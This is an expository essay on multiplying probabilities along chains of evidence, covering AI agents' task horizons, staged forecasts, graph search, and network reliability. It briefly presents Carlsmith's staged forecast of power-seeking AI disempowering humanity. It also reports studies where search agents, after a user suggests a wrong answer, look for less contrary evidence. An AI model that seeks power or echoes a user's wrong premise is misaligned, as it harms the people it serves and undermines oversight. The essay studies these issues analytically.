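A long task can have hundreds of small steps rather than a few milestones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would take. The probability of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length squares the probability. This pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

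Ord's model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the ratio at between a quarter and a sixth across models, which fits a constant failure rate less well.

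Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how accuracy on individual steps affects the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ, so a small gain in p can add many steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. To test whether real models behave like this, the researchers gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns.

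The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer. To isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Larger models handled long conversations better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong.

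When a model's errors make later errors more likely, multiplying its average accuracy at each step underestimates the probability of a flawless run, because the average includes runs that have already gone wrong. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time until its first mistake and 80% of the time afterwards has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 probability of completing 50 steps without an error. An evaluator who multiplied the average accuracies at the 50 steps would get about 0.08. However, the lower accuracy after an error matters a great deal for tasks where an agent can repair its mistakes.

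Rounding the per-step success rate also becomes a problem in long chains. GPT-5, the best reasoning model in the 2025 comparison, added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the steps were independent, that would require a success rate of about 0.9999 per step. Someone who measured 0.999 would have predicted success 11% of the time.

Some systems multiply the confidence that an agent reports at each step and flag the run as a likely failure if the product is low. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this method by replacing the reported confidences with numbers that contain no information about confidence. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based world, these substitutes identified failed runs about as well as the real confidences did, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and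 1 is perfect. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks as a run gets longer, and long runs on this benchmark tend to be failures, so the product was probably detecting length. The effect was weaker on an online-shopping benchmark and small on a third, so the reported confidences may add something there.

By February 2026, Ord had abandoned the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's results with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

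P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t / s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes if k is 1 and 37 seconds if k is 0.6.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like these can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent's successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easier ones, and the overall curve will flatten as though the agent were becoming more reliable. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. A task's difficulty affects the chance of failure in every minute, just as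 the trend in the four-stage example affects every stage.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate the explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. The failure rate rises within tasks if both runs succeed more often than that, and falls if they do so less often. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. In the older of two data releases, all five of the strongest models showed a rising rate. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. The test assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer task and that difficulty is distributed in the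 same way at every length. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

The repeated runs also give a reason not to multiply success rates across attempts. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may be solving largely the same half of them every time.

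### Two staged forecasts

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
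| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
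| **All six** | **5%** |

Carlsmith considered these numbers tentative and gave a range from 0.1% to 40% for the overall probability. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The second forecast was a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated the chance of "transformative" AI by 2043. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour. They listed ten events that would all have to happen.

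| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
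| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The software stages look much more likely at the end of 2026 than they did to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. METR's 50% horizon for the best model was about an hour in early 2025, and the Claude models described earlier are far beyond that, so a 60% probability for the algorithms is too low. The second stage is probably more likely now too, at least for work on a computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected learning to be slow because AI would have to gain much of its experience in the real world, as self-driving cars do, rather than in fast parallel simulations. That argument is weaker for coding, where a machine can run and grade many attempts at once, but it still has some force for physical skills, which their definition of transformative AI includes.

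Changing these two stages doesn't settle whether the forecast's conclusion is right. If both were certain and the other eight numbers stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. Making the cost stage certain too would raise it to 10%. So the most important disagreement is about the cost stage's 16%, which depends largely on how much computing power it takes to match a brain. In Carlsmith's forecast, making the first claim certain raises the total from 5% to 8%, and the remaining doubt is mostly about alignment and whether people could contain a failure.

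Learning only that an early stage has succeeded shouldn't change the later stages' probabilities, because they already assume that success. But forecasters usually also learn details such as when the stage succeeded, and these can change the later probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that algorithms arriving in 2038 would leave only a few years to train the systems on nearly every human job. If the algorithms arrive a decade earlier, the later stages have more time, and their probabilities should rise.

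### The dispute over multiple stages

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy". He blames it on people failing to condition on earlier stages, being reluctant to give extreme probabilities, and forgetting other routes to the same outcome. Because of that reluctance, a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. For example, someone who gives each of ten stages about 70% will arrive at about 3%.

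Critics disagree about which of these problems is most serious. One contributor to the online debate argues that missed routes get too much attention and correlated stages too little. In Carlsmith's argument, for example, a catastrophe of the relevant kind would usually require most of his claims to be true, though people could perhaps lose control to a large system of individually well-behaved AIs. Correlation is the harder problem on this view, because a forecaster who has been wrong about three stages ought to doubt the whole model behind the fourth probability, but it is hard to know what to replace that model with.

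The same contributor looked at the probabilities Carlsmith's reviewers gave his six claims. Six claims make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, reviewers who gave one claim a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 0.4%. But the pairs overlap, so they aren't independent, and the contributor had to split up some combined figures from one reviewer, which may have created agreement between claims. The contributor calls the evidence very weak and admits that the post might not have included it if the result had gone the other way.

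The correlations show that reviewers have general outlooks that affect all their answers, not that any one reviewer conditioned badly. They do matter for how to combine a panel's estimates. If three of four reviewers give every one of four stages 0.95 and the fourth gives every stage 0.35, the average for each stage is 0.8 and the product of the averages is 0.41, while the average of their four separate products is 0.61. Anyone who wants the panel's average conclusion should multiply each reviewer's probabilities first and then average the products.

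Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection. They agreed that multiplying ten numbers almost guarantees a small result and that AI progress, running costs and chip production are strongly correlated. But they said their probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages. For example, their 46% for chips and power was far above what they would have said without that condition. They had also lowered some probabilities because a world close to transformative AI would face more danger of war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

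This reply answers the formal objection, but it can't show that the adjustments were large enough, which nobody has a way to measure for a single forecast. One critic objected to the stages themselves, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Much better algorithms, for instance, would reduce the need for cheap computing. Requiring every area to reach its own target is then like estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetric, the correct chance is 1 in 2, but this method gives 1 in 32. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their cost stage already allowed for algorithms better than the brain's. If so, the 16% estimate for that stage depends on a great deal of judgement that the ten-stage list doesn't show.

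Carlsmith defended the method on more practical grounds. He noted that people routinely make arguments with many premises and usually leave out the probabilities. Writing the probabilities down lets a critic say which premise is wrong. He expected that most people who rejected his total would disagree with particular numbers rather than with the practice of multiplying them.

Some evidence, including the legal and military experiments described earlier, suggests that breaking a question into parts improves the answer. The milestone test also supports this for necessary stages with measured success rates, since the product was about right on nine of ten tasks. A forecaster of political events who joined the discussion of Carlsmith's report said that forecasters in his field also break questions into steps, but use about four at most. He thought this helped because people tend to overestimate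 the chance that a warning sign leads to something dramatic, and asking about each step lowers the estimate. This one forecaster's experience suggests that lowering estimates may be useful for some questions and harmful for others.

There is also little evidence that long staged forecasts are systematically too low. The best-known example, Silver's, became famous because it failed. Sanders had finished near the top of a technology-forecasting tournament with about 10,000 entrants, but he told readers not to put much weight on that, and few of the tournament's questions resembled a ten-stage forecast over twenty years. A fair test would compare the accuracy of staged and unstaged forecasts of the same events, including events that didn't happen.

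## Searching a graph for the strongest chain

Each forecast so far had a single chain, written out in advance. An evidence graph usually contains many chains from an observation to the claim of interest, and a forecaster may want the strongest one, the chain with the highest product of edge probabilities. In a small graph, a computer can calculate the product for every chain. If each of 20 claims has an arrow to every later one, about 262,000 chains run from the first to the last. With 60 claims there are about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is too many to list.

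If the links are independent, a method from route planning finds the strongest chain much faster. It treats the number on an arrow as the probability that the link *works*, meaning that its inference is sound in this case. A chain works if all its links work, so the probability that it works is the product of the numbers on its arrows. As before, this product is only a minimum for the probability of the last claim.

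### Turning probabilities into distances

Route planners add distances, whereas a chain's probability is a product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−log(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = (−log p₁) + (−log p₂) + (−log p₃)

Each link with probability p gets a weight of −log p, which is zero for a certain link and rises as the link becomes less probable. The chain with the lowest total weight has the highest product of probabilities. With natural logarithms, a total weight of w means a product of e⁻ʷ.

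The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route in 1956:

1. Give the starting node a cost of 0 and every other node an infinite cost.
2. Settle the cheapest node that is not yet settled, which makes its cost final.
3. For each arrow leaving that node, add the arrow's cost to the node's cost. If the total is lower than the cost recorded at the other end, replace that cost and note where the route came from.
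4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the goal is settled.

An example graph has four nodes. O is a developer's announcement of a new coding model and its benchmark score. P is the claim that the model does well on new problems like those in the benchmark, Q that it can fix bugs in a large codebase, and T that it can finish a week-long software project without help.

| Link | Probability that it works | Cost |
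|---|---|---|
| O → P | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| O → Q | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| P → Q | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| P → T | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| Q → T | 0.7 | 0.357 |

The algorithm settles O first and records distances of 0.105 for P and 0.693 for Q. It settles P next because P has the smaller distance. Going through P lowers the distance to Q to 0.329 and gives T a first distance of 1.022. The algorithm then settles Q, which lowers the distance to T to 0.685. T is the only node left, so the search ends. The strongest chain is O → P → Q → T, with probability e^(−0.685) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. It has one more link than either of the other two chains, whose probabilities are 0.36 and 0.35.

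The 0.5 on the arrow from O to Q makes sense as the probability that a direct inference from the announcement to Q is sound. It would be inconsistent as the probability of Q given O, because the route through P already makes Q at least 72% likely. People who put numbers on arrows should decide which of these they mean.

Dijkstra's algorithm needs to store only one distance per node, for two reasons. Adding links never reduces a route's total distance, so no route found later can improve on a settled node's distance. The shortest route to T through Q must also start with the shortest route to Q, since a shorter start would shorten the whole route.

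A poorly chosen distance can make the search return a weak chain. Costa, Petrenko and colleagues (2017), in *On the calculation of betweenness centrality in marine connectivity studies*, point out two published studies of sea currents that used the probabilities themselves as distances, so that the "shortest" routes were improbable ones. In the graph above, using either p or 1/p as the distance selects O → Q → T, the weakest of the three chains. Counting links can fail too. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the route with the fewest links has a probability of 10⁻⁸, while a route with one more link has a probability of 10⁻⁶.

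A forecaster may also want the next-strongest chains. *Conditional Reliability in Uncertain Graphs* (Khan, Bonchi and colleagues, 2016) uses the same costs with a related algorithm that returns any chosen number of the most reliable paths. When a graph is too large to search fully, programs often use *beam search*, which keeps only the best few partial chains at each step. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also drops partial chains that score below a threshold. These shortcuts can lose the best chain. For example, if one chain has links of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has links of 0.6 and 0.95, a search that keeps only one partial chain will choose the first because it starts with the stronger link, even though its product is 0.45 and the other's is 0.57. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the stronger chain because it returns to the 0.6 node before it settles the goal.

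### Links with a hidden common cause

In the graphs of Khan and colleagues, the probability of a link can depend on outside conditions, but the links are independent once someone has chosen the conditions. Chang and Amir (2012), in *Reachability Under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when the condition is unknown. Their hidden variable X plays the same part as the trend in the four-stage forecast: each link's probability of failing depends on the state of X, and within a state the links fail independently. The probability that a chain works is again an average over the states:

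P(chain works) = the sum, over every state i, of P(X = i) × the product of P(link works | X = i)

With only one state, this is the ordinary problem, and Dijkstra's algorithm solves it. (Chang and Amir's text gives the cost of a link as the log of one over its *failure* probability. This must be a slip, since it would make reliable links expensive. The cost needed is minus the log of the probability of not failing.)

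The algorithm can pick the wrong chain even with only two states. Suppose a developer's disclosure about its model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Two alternative links lead to the middle claim that the model does well on new problems. Link A relies on the developer's own test results, and link B on a small trial by an outside group. Another link leads from the middle claim to the week-long project and relies on the developer's account of how its test problems compare with real work.

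| | Disclosure reliable | Disclosure unreliable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link A works | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Link B works | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Second link works | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and the second link work | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B and the second link work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |

The true values are 0.45 for the chain through A and 0.30 for the chain through B. If A works, the disclosure is 90% likely to be reliable, so the second link will probably work too, whereas B provides no information about the disclosure. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the chain through A and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the chain through B, which wrongly ranks B first.

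Dijkstra's algorithm goes wrong at the middle node. It keeps B, the better route to that node at 0.6 against 0.5, and permanently discards A, even though the best route to the end goes through A. The mistake doesn't depend on finely chosen numbers, since with the other numbers unchanged, the algorithm picks the wrong chain whenever A works more than 60% of the time under reliable disclosure.

So a search has to track how each partial chain does in each hidden state, and it can safely drop a chain only if another is at least as good in every state. The number of partial chains worth keeping may double with every node. Chang and Amir prove that finding the most reliable path is NP-hard, so a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

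Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a graph. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". Two parallel links join each node to the next, so choosing a chain means choosing true or false for each variable. Each condition adds three equally likely hidden states, one for each way of meeting it, and extra links ensure that a chain can work in at most one of the three. With m conditions there are 3m states, and a chain with probability 1/3 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

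Work on communication networks has reached similar results. *Optimization Problems in Correlated Networks* (2015) proves that finding the shortest path is NP-hard under one model of correlated link costs. *Robust Routing in Interdependent Networks* (2017) reports that when nodes depend on shared supplies, even getting very close to the lowest possible failure probability is NP-hard. These results all concern the worst case. A forecaster with 20 claims can still have a computer check every chain, using the average over states to score each one.

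### A lower bound and an approximation

Chang and Amir also give a quantity that is easy to maximise. For each link, take the average of log p over the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities, and add up these averages along the chain. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. For any chain, therefore:

the sum over i of P(X = i) × log P(chain works | X = i) ≤ log P(chain works)

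The left side is a sum over links, so the search again needs to store only one number per node, and the best route through a node again starts with the best route to it. Raising e to the highest such sum gives a lower bound on the best chain's probability.

The bound is useless in the disclosure example, because the second link has probability 0 in one state and the log of 0 is minus infinity. Suppose instead that the second link works with probability 0.95 or 0.2, depending on the state. The bound is then 0.13 for the chain through A and 0.26 for the chain through B, while the true probabilities are 0.44 and 0.35. The method guarantees that some chain reaches at least 0.26, but it selects the chain through B even though the chain through A is stronger. The bound is therefore safer to use as a minimum than as a way to choose between chains, because averaging logarithms penalises links that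 do very badly in one state, even if the rest of the chain would have failed in that state anyway.

Chang and Amir's approximation chooses better because it keeps a separate probability for each state. At the middle node of the original example, these probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for A and (0.6, 0.6) for B. The algorithm keeps both pairs, the second link turns them into (0.9, 0) and (0.6, 0), and averaging gives 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B. To limit how many partial chains it keeps in a large graph, the algorithm rounds the log-probabilities to a grid and keeps only one partial chain for each combination of rounded values at each node.

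This method finds a chain with a probability of at least OPT^(1+ε), where OPT is the probability of the best chain. A smaller ε requires a finer grid. If ε = 0.1 and the best chain has a probability of 0.45, the method finds one with a probability of at least about 0.42. The running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of hidden states. Two or three states are manageable. Ten separate yes-or-no causes make 1,024 states, though Chang and Amir note that the problem is often easier when each cause affects only some of the links.

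### Why the winning chain tends to look too strong

All of this assumes that the edge probabilities are correct, but they are estimates, and a search for the highest product will tend to pick a chain whose probabilities are overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

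The effect is larger when there are more options and smaller when their true values are further apart. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, and with 30 options by about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their earlier simulation, put the average error at 0.54 when the true values of three options are 1 apart and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper had given 0.22 for values 1 apart.

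Suppose ten chains each have a true probability of 0.30, and the forecaster's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will be about 0.45 on average. Chains in one graph usually share links, so their errors are correlated and picking the highest estimate overstates the probability by less. But an error in a link that all the chains share affects every estimate, and choosing among them doesn't reveal it.

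Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what the forecaster would expect of a typical option. If the true probabilities of chains vary about as much as the errors do, a simple version halves the distance between each estimate and the average. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between choosing well, estimating the value of the best option, and estimating the value of the chosen option. A forecaster who reports the probability of the chain the search selected needs the estimate for the chosen option.

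Another remedy is to have someone else re-estimate the winning chain from fresh evidence. This removes the effect of random errors but not of shared ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, set up so that no policy could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. The paper also shows that estimating on separate halves of the data does not prevent this if the models are biased. Similarly, two forecasters who both overrate what a benchmark reveals about real work would confirm each other's estimates.

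Search can also favour chains that skip steps. Four careful links of 0.9 have a product of 0.66, so a search would instead choose a single overconfident link of 0.7 from a benchmark to a week-long project. Jensen, Jensen and colleagues (2013) encountered this problem in *Probabilistic inference and ranking of gene regulatory pathways as a shortest-path problem*, where they used minus-log costs and Dijkstra's algorithm to work out how genes regulate each other in simulated data. The paths they found were on average shorter than the true ones, because wrong shortcuts had higher products. The correlation between a path's probability and its accuracy was weak and most often negative, when it should have been positive. Jensen and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of how they measured accuracy. They also acknowledge that neighbouring links were not independent, since the same comparison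 of three genes contributed to both probabilities.

The strongest path did contain useful information in a larger biological test. *Biomine* (Eronen and Toivonen, 2012) used a 2007 database of genes and proteins to predict which pairs of proteins would be newly listed as interacting by 2010. Given one pair that was later listed and one that wasn't, the probability of the strongest path ranked the listed pair higher 73% of the time, and the probability that at least one path exists did so 74% of the time. A method based on random walks through the graph reached 82%. The test measured only ranking, so it doesn't show that the path probabilities were calibrated.

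### Searching only for support

A search that ends at "the model can finish the project" returns only chains that lead to that claim. Finding chains that lead to the opposite claim requires a separate search, done with similar effort. A second search won't help, though, if the person or program that built the graph mostly looked for supporting evidence.

Language models that search for evidence can have this problem. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about fictional worlds, a small set of documents for each and eight uses of a search-and-read tool. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna found any document against that answer then fell by 55.5 percentage points, and the share for GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 41. Both models' accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Claude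 Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found opposing documents about as often as before, but their accuracy still fell by 15 to 22 points. Three other Claude models showed no clear harm. When Xiao and Yu told models to look at the other side, opening more opposing documents sometimes went with lower accuracy.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, asked somewhat older models to find a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. The models mostly proposed examples that fitted their current guess. Encouraging them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for six models that reasoned before answering, but made no difference on average for five run without such reasoning. Testing examples that fit a guess is not always a bias, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, because such a test can refute a guess that is broader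 than the true rule.

Missing one chain can change a forecast a lot. In the first benchmark example, a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.63. Independent opposing evidence with a ratio of 1/3 would bring it back down to 0.36. Failing to find such evidence makes it less likely to exist, but how much less depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose there is an even chance that the evidence exists. After a search finds nothing, that chance falls to 9% if the search would have found existing evidence 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it would have found it 20% of the time.

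## Combining chains that share links

If a claim can come true by several routes, its probability depends on more than the strongest chain. The forecaster needs the probability that at least one chain works. The simplest way to combine the chains is *noisy-OR*, which multiplies their probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one:

P(at least one chain works) = 1 − (1 − P(chain 1)) × (1 − P(chain 2)) × ...

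Noisy-OR is correct if the chains fail independently, but chains that share a link tend to fail together.

Suppose a developer could use either a larger training run or much more reinforcement learning to build a model that finishes week-long software projects. Both methods need a new data centre, which has a 0.5 probability of opening on time. If it does, each method has a 0.8 probability of success, independently of the other. Each chain has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and combining them with noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. But neither method can work without the data centre, so the combined probability can't be above 0.5. The correct value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48.

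Noisy-OR treats the two chains as if each depended on its own data centre. With ten methods instead of two, it gives 0.99, but the true probability is still just under 0.5.

### Exact answers for small graphs

One exact method is to condition on the shared link. The forecaster calculates the answer once with the link working and once with it failed, then averages the two, weighting each by its probability: 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.48. Conditioning works in any graph, but each additional link conditioned on can double the number of cases.

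*Inclusion and exclusion* starts from the chains instead. Adding the probabilities of two chains counts the cases where both work twice, so the forecaster subtracts those cases once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Both chains work if the data centre opens and both methods succeed, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that at least one chain works is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.48. Noisy-OR subtracts only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because it multiplies by the data centre's 0.5 twice. For n chains, the full inclusion-exclusion formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so ten chains need 1,023 terms.

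A third method simplifies the graph by merging links. Two links in series with probabilities p and q, with nothing joining or leaving between them, become one link with probability pq. Two parallel links, which have the same start and end, become one link with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). In the example, the two parallel links of 0.8 become one of 0.96, which merges with the 0.5 link in series to give 0.48. The parallel step is a noisy-OR, and it is exact here because it combines two independent links rather than two chains that share a link.

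The four-node graph used to illustrate Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't shrink this way. Its links are O → P (0.9), O → Q (0.5), P → Q (0.8), P → T (0.4) and Q → T (0.7), and no two of them are in series or parallel. Conditioning on O → P solves the problem:

- If O → P works, Q is reachable with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The route to T through Q then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and adding the direct link from P gives 1 − 0.37 × 0.6 = 0.778.
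- If O → P fails, only O → Q → T is left, with probability 0.35.

The average is 0.9 × 0.778 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.735. The strongest chain alone has a probability of 0.504, and noisy-OR over all three chains gives 0.79.

### Why large graphs are hard

Calculating this probability amounts to counting. Arora and Barak (2006) explain this in *Complexity Theory* with a network whose parts each fail with probability 1/2. Every pattern of working and failed parts is then equally likely, so the probability of a complete route is the share of patterns that contain one. The four-node graph has 32 patterns, 15 of which contain a chain from O to T, so the probability would be 15/32, or 0.47, if each link had probability 1/2. A graph with 50 links has about 10¹⁵ patterns.

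*Two-terminal reliability* is the engineering term for the probability that one chosen node can reach another. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting a puzzle's solutions when any proposed solution is easy to check. He proved that two-terminal reliability is #P-complete, which means that a fast exact method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. One such problem is counting the solutions to a 3-SAT puzzle, and even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

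Evidence graphs usually have no cycles, but *The Complexity of Reliability Computations in Planar and Acyclic Graphs* (Provan, 1986) proves that the problem remains #P-complete for such graphs, even if they can be drawn without crossing links and no node has more than three links. The problem is easy, however, for graphs that can be reduced to a single link through series and parallel steps.

All these results assume independent links. Combining the chains is hard even then, because they overlap in so many ways.

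### Sampling whole graphs

For most forecasts, an estimate from random sampling is good enough. The *Monte Carlo* method has three steps:

1. For each link, toss a coin weighted by the link's probability to decide whether it works.
2. Check whether the working links contain a complete chain.
3. Repeat many times and report the share of rounds with a complete chain.

Each link gets one toss per round, and every chain that uses it gets the same result. If the data centre fails to open in a simulated round, both methods fail. Tossing separate coins for each chain would bring back the noisy-OR error. The simulation can also handle a hidden common cause if it first draws the state of the cause and then uses the link probabilities for that state.

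If the true probability is 0.48, the standard error is about 0.016 after 1,000 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. Khan and colleagues say that good accuracy typically takes thousands of samples. Estimating very small probabilities takes far more, since a one-in-a-million outcome occurs about once in a million rounds.

Richard Karp and Michael Luby devised a method in the 1980s that avoids this problem when someone can list the chains. Each trial picks a chain at random, in proportion to its probability of working, then draws a random graph in which that chain works and records one divided by the number of working chains. The average recorded value, multiplied by the sum of the chain probabilities, estimates the probability that at least one chain works. In the data-centre example, the sum is 0.8. When one chain works, the other also works 80% of the time, so the average recorded value is 0.2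 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6, and the estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

A large graph has too many chains to list. Feng and Guo (2023), in *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic graphs*, avoided listing them in graphs without cycles by applying the Karp–Luby method at one node at a time, working backwards from the goal. Their running time was polynomial but enormous, growing roughly as n⁶m⁸ for n nodes and m links, even for modest accuracy.

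*Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) then gave a much faster method that works for every graph, with or without cycles. It estimates the probability of reaching each node, roughly from the most reachable to the least. It saves partly explored random graphs at the nodes it has reached and restarts from them, so it doesn't have to start over each time and wait for a rare success. For a relative error of ε, its running time grows roughly as nm/ε².

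These guarantees don't cover the probability that *every* chain fails. Estimates of 0.999 and 0.9995 for the probability that at least one chain succeeds are almost equal, but the second implies half as much risk that all of them fail. Feng and colleagues show that approximating small failure probabilities to a given relative error is as hard as another counting problem for which researchers expect no efficient method. Estimating how likely safeguards are to stop every route to a disaster may therefore be harder than estimating how likely the disaster is.

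### ProbLog

De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, in *ProbLog*, introduced a programming language that answers such questions directly, and first used it to discover links in biological networks. ProbLog adds probabilities to Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. A link and the definition of a chain look like this, where ":-" means "if":

```
0.8::edge(a,c).
path(From,To) :- edge(From,To).
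path(From,To) :- edge(From,Mid), path(Mid,To).
```

Under the first rule, a path exists if there is a direct link. Under the second, a path exists if there is a link to some middle node and a path from there. The query `path(a,d)` returns the probability that at least one chain from a to d works, assuming the links are independent.

*On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues, 2010) uses an example graph with six links: a → b (0.7), a → c (0.8), b → c (0.6), c → d (0.9), c → e (0.8) and e → d (0.5). ProbLog first finds every chain from a to d. It must then avoid counting the same case twice, which it can do by counting each chain only in cases where no earlier chain works.

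| Chain | Probability alone | Probability added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → c → d | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| a → b → c → d | 0.378 | 0.076 | 0.796 |
| a → c → e → d | 0.320 | 0.032 | 0.828 |
| a → b → c → e → d | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.831 |

The second chain shares c → d with the first, so it adds probability only when a → c fails, which happens 20% of the time. The last chain adds just 0.003 because it matters only if both a → c and c → d fail. Noisy-OR would give 0.90 for the four chains instead of 0.831. Series and parallel steps reduce this graph to a link of 0.884 from a to c and one of 0.94 from c to d, and their product confirms the 0.831.

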